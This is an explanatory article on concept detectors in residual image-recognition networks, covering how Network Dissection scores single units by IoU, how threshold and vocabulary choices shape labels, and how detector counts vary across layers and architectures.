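# Concept Detectors in Residual Networks and the Limits of Single-Unit Analysis

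## Residual networks, their units, and two ways to store a concept

A residual network, or ResNet, is an image-recognition network whose layers work in small groups, each of which adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design at Microsoft Research in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and won that year's ImageNet classification contest with it. Such a network computes millions of intermediate numbers between the input pixels and the output class name. Training determines what these numbers represent, without anyone choosing their meanings in advance.

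Researchers have nonetheless found units in these networks that respond to things people can name, such as dogs, lamps or striped surfaces. A unit that matches a named concept closely enough counts as a concept detector. How much anyone can conclude from such a match depends on whether the network stores the concept in a single unit or only as a pattern over many units.

### Filters, channels and units

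The basic operation is convolution. A filter (or kernel) is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter whose three rows are all −1, 0, 1 gives a sum of 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, 0 over an even grey patch, and −3 over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. Because the weights are the same at every position, it detects these edges anywhere in the image. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a filter for circles, which finds circles wherever they occur.

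Most convolutions feed into a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The −3 from the wrong-way edge becomes 0, so the later layers receive no trace of the negative value.

A colour image is made up of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces one new channel. The first layer of a ResNet has 64 filters and turns a 224×224 image into 64 channels of 112×112 values. A unit is one of these output channels, computed by applying one filter at every position of the image, and its values for one image form its activation map. Papers also call a unit a "neuron", "channel" or "filter". Filters beyond the first layer span all the channels they receive, so a 3×3 filter in a layer with 64 input channels has 3×3×64 = 576 weights. Each unit in such a layer therefore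 mixes all the units that feed it.

The receptive field of a value in an activation map is the region of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth because each layer combines values that already depend on a patch of the image. In practice, only part of the receptive field has much effect on the value. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the difference in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers and no skip connections. They covered each test image with an 11×11 patch at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much each unit's activation changed. After the last convolutional layer, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide, but the measured one averaged 72 pixels in a network trained on scenes.

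### The residual block

He and colleagues found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the explanation. The deeper network should have done at least as well on those images, because its extra layers could simply pass their input along, but training apparently had trouble finding that solution. The solution is easy to reach in a residual block, where the layers only have to output zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer version.

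The block works in three steps:

1. The input x, a stack of activation maps, goes through two or three convolutions. Their result is F(x), a stack of the same size.
2. A skip connection carries x around those convolutions unchanged, and the network adds the two stacks: y = x + F(x). The addition runs channel by channel and position by position, so channel 12 of F(x) lands on channel 12 of x.
3. A ReLU sets the negative values in y to zero, and the result is the input to the next block.

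Suppose channel 12 has the value 2 at some position. If the block computes 0 there, the channel stays at 2. If it computes 1.5, the channel becomes 3.5. If it computes −3, the sum is −1 and the ReLU after the sum makes it 0, which erases whatever the 2 represented. The block can subtract because there is no ReLU between its last convolution and the sum. The residual stream is the running total that the skip connections carry from block to block.

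Two versions of the block are common. ResNet-18 uses the basic block, which has two 3×3 convolutions. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 use the bottleneck block, in which a 1×1 convolution cuts the number of channels to a quarter, a 3×3 convolution processes these channels, and a second 1×1 convolution restores the full number. He and colleagues chose the bottleneck to limit training time. Batch normalisation follows every convolution and rescales each channel to a standard range. The number in a network's name is the number of layers with weights.

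Blocks with the same resolution and number of channels form a stage, and a ResNet has four of them.

| Stage | Other name | Map size | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | res2 | 56×56 | 2 blocks, 64 channels | 3 blocks, 256 channels | 3 blocks, 256 channels |
| layer2 | res3 | 28×28 | 2 blocks, 128 channels | 4 blocks, 512 channels | 8 blocks, 512 channels |
| layer3 | res4 | 14×14 | 2 blocks, 256 channels | 6 blocks, 1,024 channels | 36 blocks, 1,024 channels |
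| layer4 | res5 | 7×7 | 2 blocks, 512 channels | 3 blocks, 2,048 channels | 3 blocks, 2,048 channels |

At the start of a new stage, x and F(x) differ in size, so the network cannot add them directly. The usual solution is a 1×1 convolution on the skip connection, called a projection shortcut. Within a stage, the skip connection links channel 12 in one block to channel 12 in the next, but channel 12 before a projection shortcut has no special relation to channel 12 after it.

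After layer4, the network averages each activation map to one number, giving 512 averages in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, and computes a score for every class from them. A layer4 unit's map has only 49 values per image, spaced 32 pixels apart in each direction, which limits how precisely the unit can outline anything.

### Three places to read a unit

The meaning of "unit 12 of layer 5" is fairly clear in a plain network, but in a ResNet it depends on where in the block the activations are measured.

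A researcher can read a unit at three points in a residual block. The first is inside the block, after one of the earlier convolutions. The skip connection bypasses these channels, and in a bottleneck block there are fewer of them than outside it (512 versus 2,048 in layer4 of ResNet-152). The second is after the block's last convolution and normalisation, just before the sum, where the values are F(x), the block's own contribution. The third is after the sum and the ReLU, where the values combine that contribution with what was already in the stream.

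Published studies differ in where they record a unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), whose Network Dissection is the best-known method for matching units to concepts, took their ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 units from a layer named res5c, at the end of the third and last block of res5. In one version of their code, the layer's name identifies it as the element-wise sum. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, compared every channel of a block at three points: the incoming skip path, the last normalisation before the sum, and the output after the sum and ReLU.

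Whether a unit is measured before or after the sum can change the finding. Suppose a channel enters a block with high values on dogs, and the block adds nothing to it. The channel looks like a dog detector after the sum, even though the block's own contribution, measured before the sum, is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the one after the sum would place a dog detector in that block, when an earlier block produced the high values. A count of detectors "in layer4" taken after the sum therefore covers what is present in the stream at that depth, some of which may come from earlier blocks.

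### What the networks learn to do

Most of the ResNets in this literature learned one of two tasks. On ImageNet, the network trains on 1.28 million images and learns to choose among 1,000 classes, most of them kinds of object. An ImageNet image usually shows a single object that stands out from its background, according to *Designing Deep Networks for Scene Recognition* (2023). On Places365, the network learns to name the kind of place, such as a bedroom or a canyon, from 365 categories. The standard training set has 1,803,460 images, with 3,068 to 5,000 per category, according to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) in *Places*. They illustrate the difference between the datasets with the word "elevator", which is an object in ImageNet but in Places can mean the door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the observer stands.

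ImageNet and Places365 each supply one label for the whole picture. The label doesn't mark where objects are, and a photograph labeled as a bedroom has no second label for the lamp in it. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a dog unit in a network trained on ImageNet is close to what the training rewarded. A dog unit is more surprising in a network trained on Places365, where the classes are scenes. Bau and colleagues' project page shows two dog units in a ResNet trained on places, units 1573 and 1718 at res5c.

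Zhou, Khosla and colleagues write that they *fine-tuned* their Places365 ResNet-152, which normally means starting from a network already trained on another task, here presumably ImageNet. But *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the supervised networks it examines, including a Places365 ResNet-152, as trained from scratch. If both groups used the same network, the dog units in that example could be left over from ImageNet. This is plausible because when Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept.

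### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, units and concepts correspond one to one. With three units and three concepts, for example, a dog produces the activations (1, 0, 0), a car (0, 1, 0) and a lamp (0, 0, 1). The first unit's activation is enough to tell whether the picture contains a dog.

In a distributed code, a dog might produce the activations (1, 1, 0), a car (1, 0, 1) and a lamp (0, 1, 1). The first unit is active for both dogs and cars, so its value alone cannot separate them, and each of the other two is also active for two of the three objects. The units together still contain the information, since adding the first two activations and subtracting the third gives 2 for a dog and 0 for a car or a lamp. Such a weighted combination of units is a direction, and a single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

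The rest of the network can use either code equally easily, because every filter in the next layer forms a weighted sum over all incoming channels and can pick up "first plus second minus third" as easily as "first". High accuracy is therefore no evidence for a local code. The distributed code can also represent more concepts. Three on-off units can label three concepts with a local code, but seven with a distributed code, one for each pattern with at least one unit on. This requires that the concepts rarely occur together, because their patterns would then blur into each other.

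Real layers may mix the two, with several units sharing a concept or one unit contributing to several. In their 2017 paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues expected interior layers to be partly nonlocal, but they scored single units because they wanted to measure how closely concepts align with individual units.

Whether a code is local or distributed also depends on the concept. A unit that responds only to lamps is a local code for lamps, but also one element in a distributed code for bedrooms. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues made this point about scenes in 2014 and supported it by deleting objects one at a time from correctly classified photographs, stopping just before the network's classification changed. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%.

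### An early disagreement

Much of the interest in concept detectors began with that 2014 study. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories. For each unit, they took the 60 image regions that activated it most and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours up to whole scenes. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the images fit the theme. The themes in early layers were mostly colours and simple elements, and objects became more common in later layers.

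Of the 256 units after the last convolution, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular type of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This suggests that the detectors don't merely reflect which objects are common in photographs. But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues allowed that the network might also rely on other kinds of representation. The 60 strongest regions also don't show what a unit does at moderate activations, which it produces most of the time.

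A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had come to nearly the opposite view. They held that meaning in the higher layers belongs to the space of activations as a whole and not to single units, because random directions in that space seemed just as meaningful as units. If that is right, a lamp unit does detect lamps, but being a single unit doesn't make it special. The disagreement has continued beyond the networks in which it began. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, still argue that studying single units systematically gives insight into what a network has learned. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a main reason for preferring directions, which is that single units often respond to several unrelated things.

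Neither of the original studies used a ResNet, and both relied on people to judge by eye whether a handful of top images belonged together. People are good at finding themes in small sets of pictures, so a fair comparison of a unit with a random direction requires a score that is computed the same way for both and uses far more images than a person can look through.

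## How Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection scores units using images in which the location of each concept is already labeled. Bau and colleagues treat every unit as a segmentation model, one that marks which pixels of an image belong to a concept such as a dog. They run the images through a trained network, mark where a unit is most active, and measure how well those areas overlap with the labeled areas for each concept, such as dogs, lamps or striped surfaces. The network needs no further training, and the same calculation works for directions as well as units.

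### The labelled images

The probe images come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues put together from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | marked pixels |
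| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | computed from the image | 59,250 | marked pixels |

The rows add up to 1,376, which is 179 too many, probably because some labels belong to more than one category. The code that Bau and colleagues released picks a primary category for each label, the one in which it covers the most area. This step would be unnecessary if every label had only one category.

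The collections use different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped distinctions of position. A pixel that one collection labels "left front cat leg" gets the labels "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". They also left out any concept with fewer than ten images. A program labelled the colours by looking up each pixel's red, green and blue values in a table and assigning the most probable of eleven common colour names.

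Some concepts have far more images than others. The score for a scene such as a bedroom is based on 38 images on average, while the score for a colour is based on tens of thousands.

### From an activation map to a score

For one unit k and one concept c, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map A_k(x).
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images, and find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed. In symbols, P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005, where a_k is a single activation value.
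3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask. The method is bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values, so that a point halfway between a 4 and an 8 gets a 6.
4. Turn the enlarged map into a binary mask M_k(x), with a 1 wherever the value reaches T_k and a 0 everywhere else. The pixels with a 1 are the unit's active region.
5. Compare the mask with L_c(x), the set of pixels labelled with the concept. Count the pixels in both (the intersection) and the pixels in at least one of them (the union), add up each count over the images, and divide.

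The result is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

An IoU of 1 means that the active region and the concept coincide exactly in every image, and 0 means that they never touch.

Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit whose values rarely pass 3 is active about as often as one whose values reach 300. The threshold is also so strict that a layer4 unit, with 49 values per image, has on average one active position in every four images. The score does not capture what the unit does below the threshold.

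The enlargement in step 3 makes deep units somewhat less accurate. If a single layer4 value is twice the threshold and all its neighbours, 32 pixels away, are zero, the active region is a blob about 32 pixels across, whether the object underneath is a round clock or a thin lamp post. The unit's score falls wherever the blob extends past the object or fails to cover it.

Step 5 adds up the counts across all images before dividing, so the result can differ from the average of the per-image IoUs. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels in one image and the unit marks exactly those pixels, while in a second image a dog covers 900 pixels and the unit marks none. The two IoUs are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The dataset-wide IoU is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, because the larger dog adds more pixels to the union.

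Bau and colleagues add up the counts for a concept only over images with at least one label from the same category. Images from the texture collection have no object labels, so if one happened to show a dog, including it would lower a dog unit's score for responding correctly. The restriction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a dog that the annotators overlooked still counts as an error if they labelled any other object in that image. According to a comment in the released code, one way of ignoring unlabelled pixels didn't work well.

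### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. The invented example below shows how much overlap this requires. Its numbers, and those in the table after it, are calculated from the formula, not measured in a network.

Suppose the images used to score a unit on a concept contain 1,000,000 pixels. The unit is active on 5,000 of them (0.5%), the concept covers 20,000, and the overlap is 3,000. The union is then 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, and the IoU is 3,000 / 22,000 = 0.136. 60% of the active pixels lie on the concept, and they cover 15% of its area.

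To reach an IoU of 0.04, the unit needs an overlap of only about 962 pixels. At that overlap, 19% of its active pixels fall on the concept, and they cover 5% of it. If the active pixels fell at random, 2% of them (100 pixels) would land on the concept, giving an IoU of about 0.004. If all 5,000 active pixels fell on the concept, the IoU would be 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25. No unit can score higher on this concept, because the threshold leaves too few active pixels to cover more of it.

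The picture changes with the size of the concept:

| Pixels the concept covers | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap needed for 0.04 | Share of active pixels on the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 | 385 | 8% | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 962 | 19% | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 250 | 2,116 | 42% | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 4,039 | 81% | 0.05 |
| 150,000 | 750 | not reachable | – | 0.03 |

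When a concept is larger than the active region, the highest possible IoU is the number of active pixels divided by the number of concept pixels. This falls below 0.04 when the concept covers more than an eighth of the image area, so a unit would not count as the concept's detector even if all its active pixels lay on it. If a concept covers fewer than 200 of the million pixels, even a unit that is active on all of it has too many active pixels elsewhere to count.

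The 0.04 cut-off is much stricter for common colours than for small objects. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can score at most 0.055 on such a colour, and about 74% of its active pixels must fall on the colour for it to reach 0.04. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, 8% is enough.

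Calling a unit a dog detector because its IoU is just over 0.04 is a much weaker claim than the word "detector" suggests in ordinary speech. The overlap is 8 to 15 times chance in the table, but most of the unit's strongest activations may fall on things other than dogs, and it may miss 95% of the area that dogs cover.

The comparison with chance is also somewhat too favourable because it treats active pixels as if they were scattered independently. Real active pixels form clumps, and for a concept with only 38 images, a few clumps that overlap it by chance can affect the score a good deal. Each unit is also scored against 1,197 concepts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be above a typical one.

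A unit's active share can differ from 0.5% on the images used to score it. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on all of Broden, but for a texture they count pixels only in images with texture labels. A unit that responds mainly to stripes might be active on 2% of the pixels in those images and almost nowhere else. If stripes also covered 2% of those pixels, the highest possible IoU would be 1, compared with 0.25 at an active share of 0.5%. A unit that responds mainly to cars might be active on only 0.1% of the same pixels, which would lower its highest possible IoU for stripes to 0.05. The figures in the table are therefore a guide to how the score behaves, and finding a particular unit's true limit requires counting its active pixels separately for each category.

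### From scores to labels and counts

A unit can exceed an IoU of 0.04 for several concepts at once. Bau and colleagues give it only the label with the highest IoU, so a unit that scores 0.11 on dogs and 0.10 on horses is labeled a dog detector, and the results omit its score on horses.

Network Dissection describes a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. This number can be far smaller than the number of detector units. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba found 858 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. These matched only 75 different objects, and more units matched dogs than any other object.

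A sample script in the code from Bau and colleagues counts detectors differently from the definition in their paper. It picks a unit's best concept within each category, so a unit that exceeds 0.04 on both a texture and an object adds to both totals. Its overall figure for "unique" detectors also sums all the detectors in each category without removing repeats. It isn't clear whether any published figure came from this script.

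The choice of 0.04 as the cut-off matters less for comparing networks than for describing a single unit. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This is a good reason to trust a ranking of networks by their number of detectors, but it doesn't help decide whether a unit that scores 0.05 deserves its concept label.

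Some units score much higher than that. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show ten selected units from the end of the last block of a ResNet trained on places, with IoUs ranging from 0.087 for a house unit to 0.293 for a train unit. At an IoU of 0.293, the share of the unit's active pixels that lie on trains depends on how much area trains cover. If trains cover as much area as the unit's active region, 45% of the active pixels lie on them. If trains cover 3.4 times as much, all of the active pixels do. Activity in the wrong place and missed parts of the concept both lower the IoU, so we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

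### Changing the activation threshold

The 0.5% in step 2 is also a choice, and it affects which label a unit gets. In their longer 2017 account of the method, Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They found fewer objects below 0.5%, and as they raised it above that level, more units received labels for colours, textures and other general concepts.

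For example, at a threshold of 0.5%, one unit best matches paintings and another best matches horses. With a looser threshold, the best match for both is the colour brown.

It's tempting to conclude that the horse unit is "really" a brown unit with a preference for horses. There's something to this, since the moderate activations of both units do favour brown. But the arithmetic of the IoU pushes in the same direction. Take another invented case with a million pixels, where horses cover 5,000 and brown covers 100,000:

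| | Strict threshold (0.5%) | Loose threshold (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Active pixels | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Active pixels on horses | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Active pixels on brown | 4,000 | 28,000 |
| IoU with horses | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| IoU with brown | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The label changes from horse to brown, even though the share of active pixels on brown has fallen from 80% to 70%. This is mostly because the active region has grown from 5,000 pixels, a good fit for a small concept, to 40,000, a good fit for a large one. A label from Network Dissection therefore describes a unit at one level of activation, at which concepts of a certain size have an advantage.

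Zhou and colleagues defend the strict threshold by arguing that it reveals in detail what a unit is selective for. This is reasonable if the strongest activations are of interest. A loose threshold also makes the 0.04 cut-off less meaningful, because the IoU expected by chance grows with the share of pixels on which the unit is active. If a unit is active on 4% of the pixels and a concept covers 20%, random overlap already gives an IoU of about 0.034.

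### Five biases the authors name

Zhou and colleagues list five possible biases, three of which limit what the method can find. A unit may respond to something that Broden doesn't contain, and some of these things are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. A unit may also respond to something more specific than any Broden concept, like the leg of a wooden stool, and then score too low on "chair" to count as a detector. Finally, several units may represent a concept together, which scoring each unit separately can't detect.

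The fixed threshold adds to the difficulty in the stool leg case. Suppose that, in the million pixels from before, stool legs cover 500 and chairs as a whole cover 20,000. The unit responds most strongly to stool legs and marks all 500 of their pixels, but the threshold gives it 5,000 active pixels, so the other 4,500 must fall elsewhere. If none of these lie on chairs, the IoU with "chair" is 500 / 24,500, or 0.02, and the unit is not counted.

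The fourth bias is geometric. Bau and colleagues place each activation value at the centre of its receptive field when they enlarge the map, but the part of the field that drives the unit may lie off-centre, which shifts the active region by a few pixels. This shift hardly matters for large objects, but it can reduce the overlap considerably for small parts such as eyes or door handles.

These four biases all tend to lower the number of detectors. The remaining one may favour large networks when counts of unique detectors are compared, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. The last stage of ResNet-152 has eight times as many units as the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues also report the detector ratio, the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units, but they prefer the count because it better reflects how many different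 concepts a network covers. The ratio is also biased, since it falls when several units detect the same concept, as they did for dogs in the ResNet above.

A low score is weak evidence that a unit has no clear meaning. The unit may respond to a concept that isn't in the dictionary, or to one that covers too much or too little image area to score well.

### What changed in 2020

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), the group replaced the human labels used in *Network Dissection* with labels from Unified Perceptual Parsing, a segmentation network trained on the ADE images. Colours still come from a lookup table. On the paper's project page, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain that they switched because a segmentation model can label any image, including the kind the examined network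 trained on and images produced by a generative network, for which no human labels exist.

For classifiers, the probe images are now the Places365 validation images, which weren't used to train the examined network. Every image has labels of every kind, so the sums include all images, and the active share is the same for all concepts. The formula is the same ratio as before, written with probabilities instead of pixel counts.

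The vocabulary has also changed. It has grown to 1,825 concepts, but the paper lists only objects, parts, materials and colours, with no whole scenes or textures. A unit that counted as a "striped" detector in 2017 would therefore get a different label or none. Most of the growth is in parts, which now number 1,452. To find units that specialise in one side of an object, the group added the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as separate parts. With 335 object classes, these halves could account for 1,340 of the parts.

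Automatic labels contain more mistakes than human labels. The segmentation model's own mean IoU, measured against human labels, is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. For an object class with average IoU, a unit that outlined every instance perfectly would score only about 0.23 against the model's labels. Errors can also raise a score. For example, if the segmentation model and the examined network both misclassify a certain kind of roof as a boat, the error counts as agreement.

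The group also loosened the activation threshold from the top 0.5% to the top 1% but kept the minimum IoU for a detector at 4%, which makes detection easier. In the example with a million pixels and a concept of 20,000, a unit now has 10,000 active pixels and needs about 12% of them on the concept, compared with 19% before. For a concept of 100,000 pixels, the required share falls from 81% to 42%. Detector counts from 2017 and 2020 are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

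The 2020 paper includes a useful check on what a modest IoU can mean. In VGG-16, a plain network without skip connections that had been trained to classify scenes, unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. When the unit's peak activation was used to sort ImageNet photographs into airplanes and everything else, the balanced accuracy was 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. The IoU measures only how well the unit's active region outlines the airplane, so a unit can outline airplanes poorly and still be fairly good at detecting whether a picture contains one.

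## How many concept detectors appear at each depth

The later layers of image-recognition networks have more object and scene detectors than the earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues found this in all four networks they compared layer by layer, each trained on Places365. They dissected all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and selected layers of VGG-16, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network whose blocks apply filters of several sizes side by side. They attribute the trend to each layer building on the one before it, which lets deeper layers represent more visually complex things.

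Their paper shows the counts only in a chart and doesn't give exact numbers for the stages of ResNet-152. The evidence on ResNets therefore mostly shows the direction of the trend, and the most detailed figures come from older networks.

### ResNet-50 from early to late layers

The same trend appears in ResNet-50 with a different score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) labels units by how well they align with short text descriptions, such as "a dog", rather than by IoU. Colours and textures make up a larger share of the labels in early layers, and animals and other objects make up a larger share in late layers. In the last layer, 146 units match dogs, 34 match insects, 32 match food and 31 match birds. These counts are not comparable with those from Network Dissection, but finding the same trend with both methods suggests that it isn't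 an artefact of one scoring method.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran Network Dissection on ResNet-50 in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They scored 3,904 units from the first convolution and the ends of the four stages. Their ResNet-50 results are totals for the whole network, such as 127 colour units (about 3%) after standard ImageNet training. They label each unit with its highest-scoring concept and do not state a minimum IoU, so some of the 127 might not count as detectors at the usual cut-off of 0.04.

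The peak comes earlier under a different kind of measurement. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) trained classifiers to recognise Broden concepts from the activations of a whole ResNet-50 stage. Their average accuracy was highest at the third stage (0.844), which also produced the most classifiers above 75%. This is compatible with the rise in object detectors towards the end of the network, because a classifier can combine many units and the average also covers simpler concepts such as colours. But a layer with more detectors doesn't necessarily contain more information about concepts. It may only have more concepts that single units can detect on their own.

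### The full profile of AlexNet

The only complete table of concept detectors by layer and category comes from a study with human raters, and it covers AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier version of Places365. AlexNet is not a ResNet, so its conv3 does not specifically correspond to a ResNet's layer3.

The study starts from descriptions that Mechanical Turk workers wrote in 2014, three for each unit. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common description, or the one with the highest confidence if the workers disagreed. Other raters then judged whether that description was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable if it was. In a final round, raters saw either the human description or the Network Dissection label, without knowing which it was, and voted on whether it fitted most of the patches.

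| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
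| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The category rows add up to the number of interpretable units, so they count units with a valid human description, regardless of IoU. The number of object units rises from 2 in conv1 to 127 in conv4, then falls to 114 in conv5 only because that layer is smaller. Their share of all units rises with each layer, from 2% to 45%, while the share of colour units falls from 38% to 5%. Texture units make up about a fifth of each layer up to conv4, then drop to 9% in conv5.

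Raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels at conv1, compared with 82% of the human descriptions for the same units. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of first-layer units well. Automatic labels and human descriptions also differed for some units in higher layers. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but its automatic label was "crosswalk".

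Textures remained difficult to label automatically throughout the network. Even at conv5, raters accepted only 39% of the automatic texture labels, compared with 75% of the object labels. Profiles based on automatic labels are therefore less reliable for the simple concepts that dominate early layers.

### Separating depth from width

In a ResNet, width increases with depth. In ResNet-152, layer1 ends with 256 units and layer4 with 2,048, so layer4 would probably match more concepts even if its units were no better at detecting them. Comparing layers of the same width avoids this problem.

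VGG-16 has such a pair in conv5_1 and conv5_3, which each have 512 units and produce 14×14 maps. The table shows how many different concepts their units match in the updated analysis of a Places365 network in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*.

| VGG-16 layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 70 |
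| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 93 |

Width can't explain why the number of object detectors nearly doubles within two layers. Part detectors peak at conv5_1, which fits the idea that the network assembles objects from parts, although the counts alone don't show this. AlexNet's conv3 and conv4 also have equal width, and between them the number of units that raters labelled as objects rose from 109 to 127, while the number labelled as colours fell from 44 to 19.

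A layer's position matters, at least in plain networks, but it is unclear whether this is due to its distance from the input or its closeness to the output. The last convolutional layer has had the most processing, but it also feeds most directly into the classification, so training may push its units towards whatever helps to tell the classes apart.

### Which architecture has the most detectors?

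Zhou and colleagues also ranked five architectures by the number of unique detectors in their last convolutional layer:

1. ResNet
2. DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block
3. VGG
4. GoogLeNet
5. AlexNet

They conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. Their ranking broadly supports this, but the 152-layer ResNet ranks above the 161-layer DenseNet they tested, and VGG-16, with 16 layers, ranks above GoogLeNet, with 22.

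The order doesn't follow width either. GoogLeNet ends with 1,024 units, twice as many as VGG-16, yet it matches fewer concepts.

VGG has the highest detector ratio, but this measure heavily penalises wide layers. AlexNet could in principle reach a ratio of 1 by matching a different concept with each of its 256 last-layer units, whereas ResNet-152 would reach only 0.58 even if it matched all 1,197 Broden concepts.

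The slides for *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, give exact counts of detectors in the last layer of a ResNet, but only for objects.

| Network | Training data | Object detectors | Different objects | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
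| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |

The slides don't give the ResNet's depth, but it is presumably ResNet-152, the only ResNet the group tested in its 2017 papers. If so, the Places ResNet has eight times as many units as AlexNet in this layer and nearly ten times as many object detectors, but those detectors cover only about twice as many different objects. It detects 0.04 different objects per unit, compared with 0.16 for AlexNet.

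Neither the count nor the ratio is a fair comparison. It would be fairer to pick 256 of the ResNet's units at random and count the objects they match. Based on the totals above, such a sample would contain about 97 of the 774 detectors. If every object had the same number of detectors, these would cover about 59 of the 84 objects. The detectors are almost certainly spread less evenly, which would lower the figure. The ResNet's lead over AlexNet's 40 objects would therefore shrink considerably and might disappear.

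A larger share of units detect an object in the ResNet than in AlexNet. Assuming 2,048 units, the share is 38% for the Places ResNet and 32% for AlexNet. With ImageNet training, the difference is much larger, at 42% and 19%. A wider layer doesn't automatically raise this share, so something else about the ResNet or its training probably contributes.

Objects with more detectors don't have noticeably better ones. In ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between the number of detectors for an object and their average IoU.

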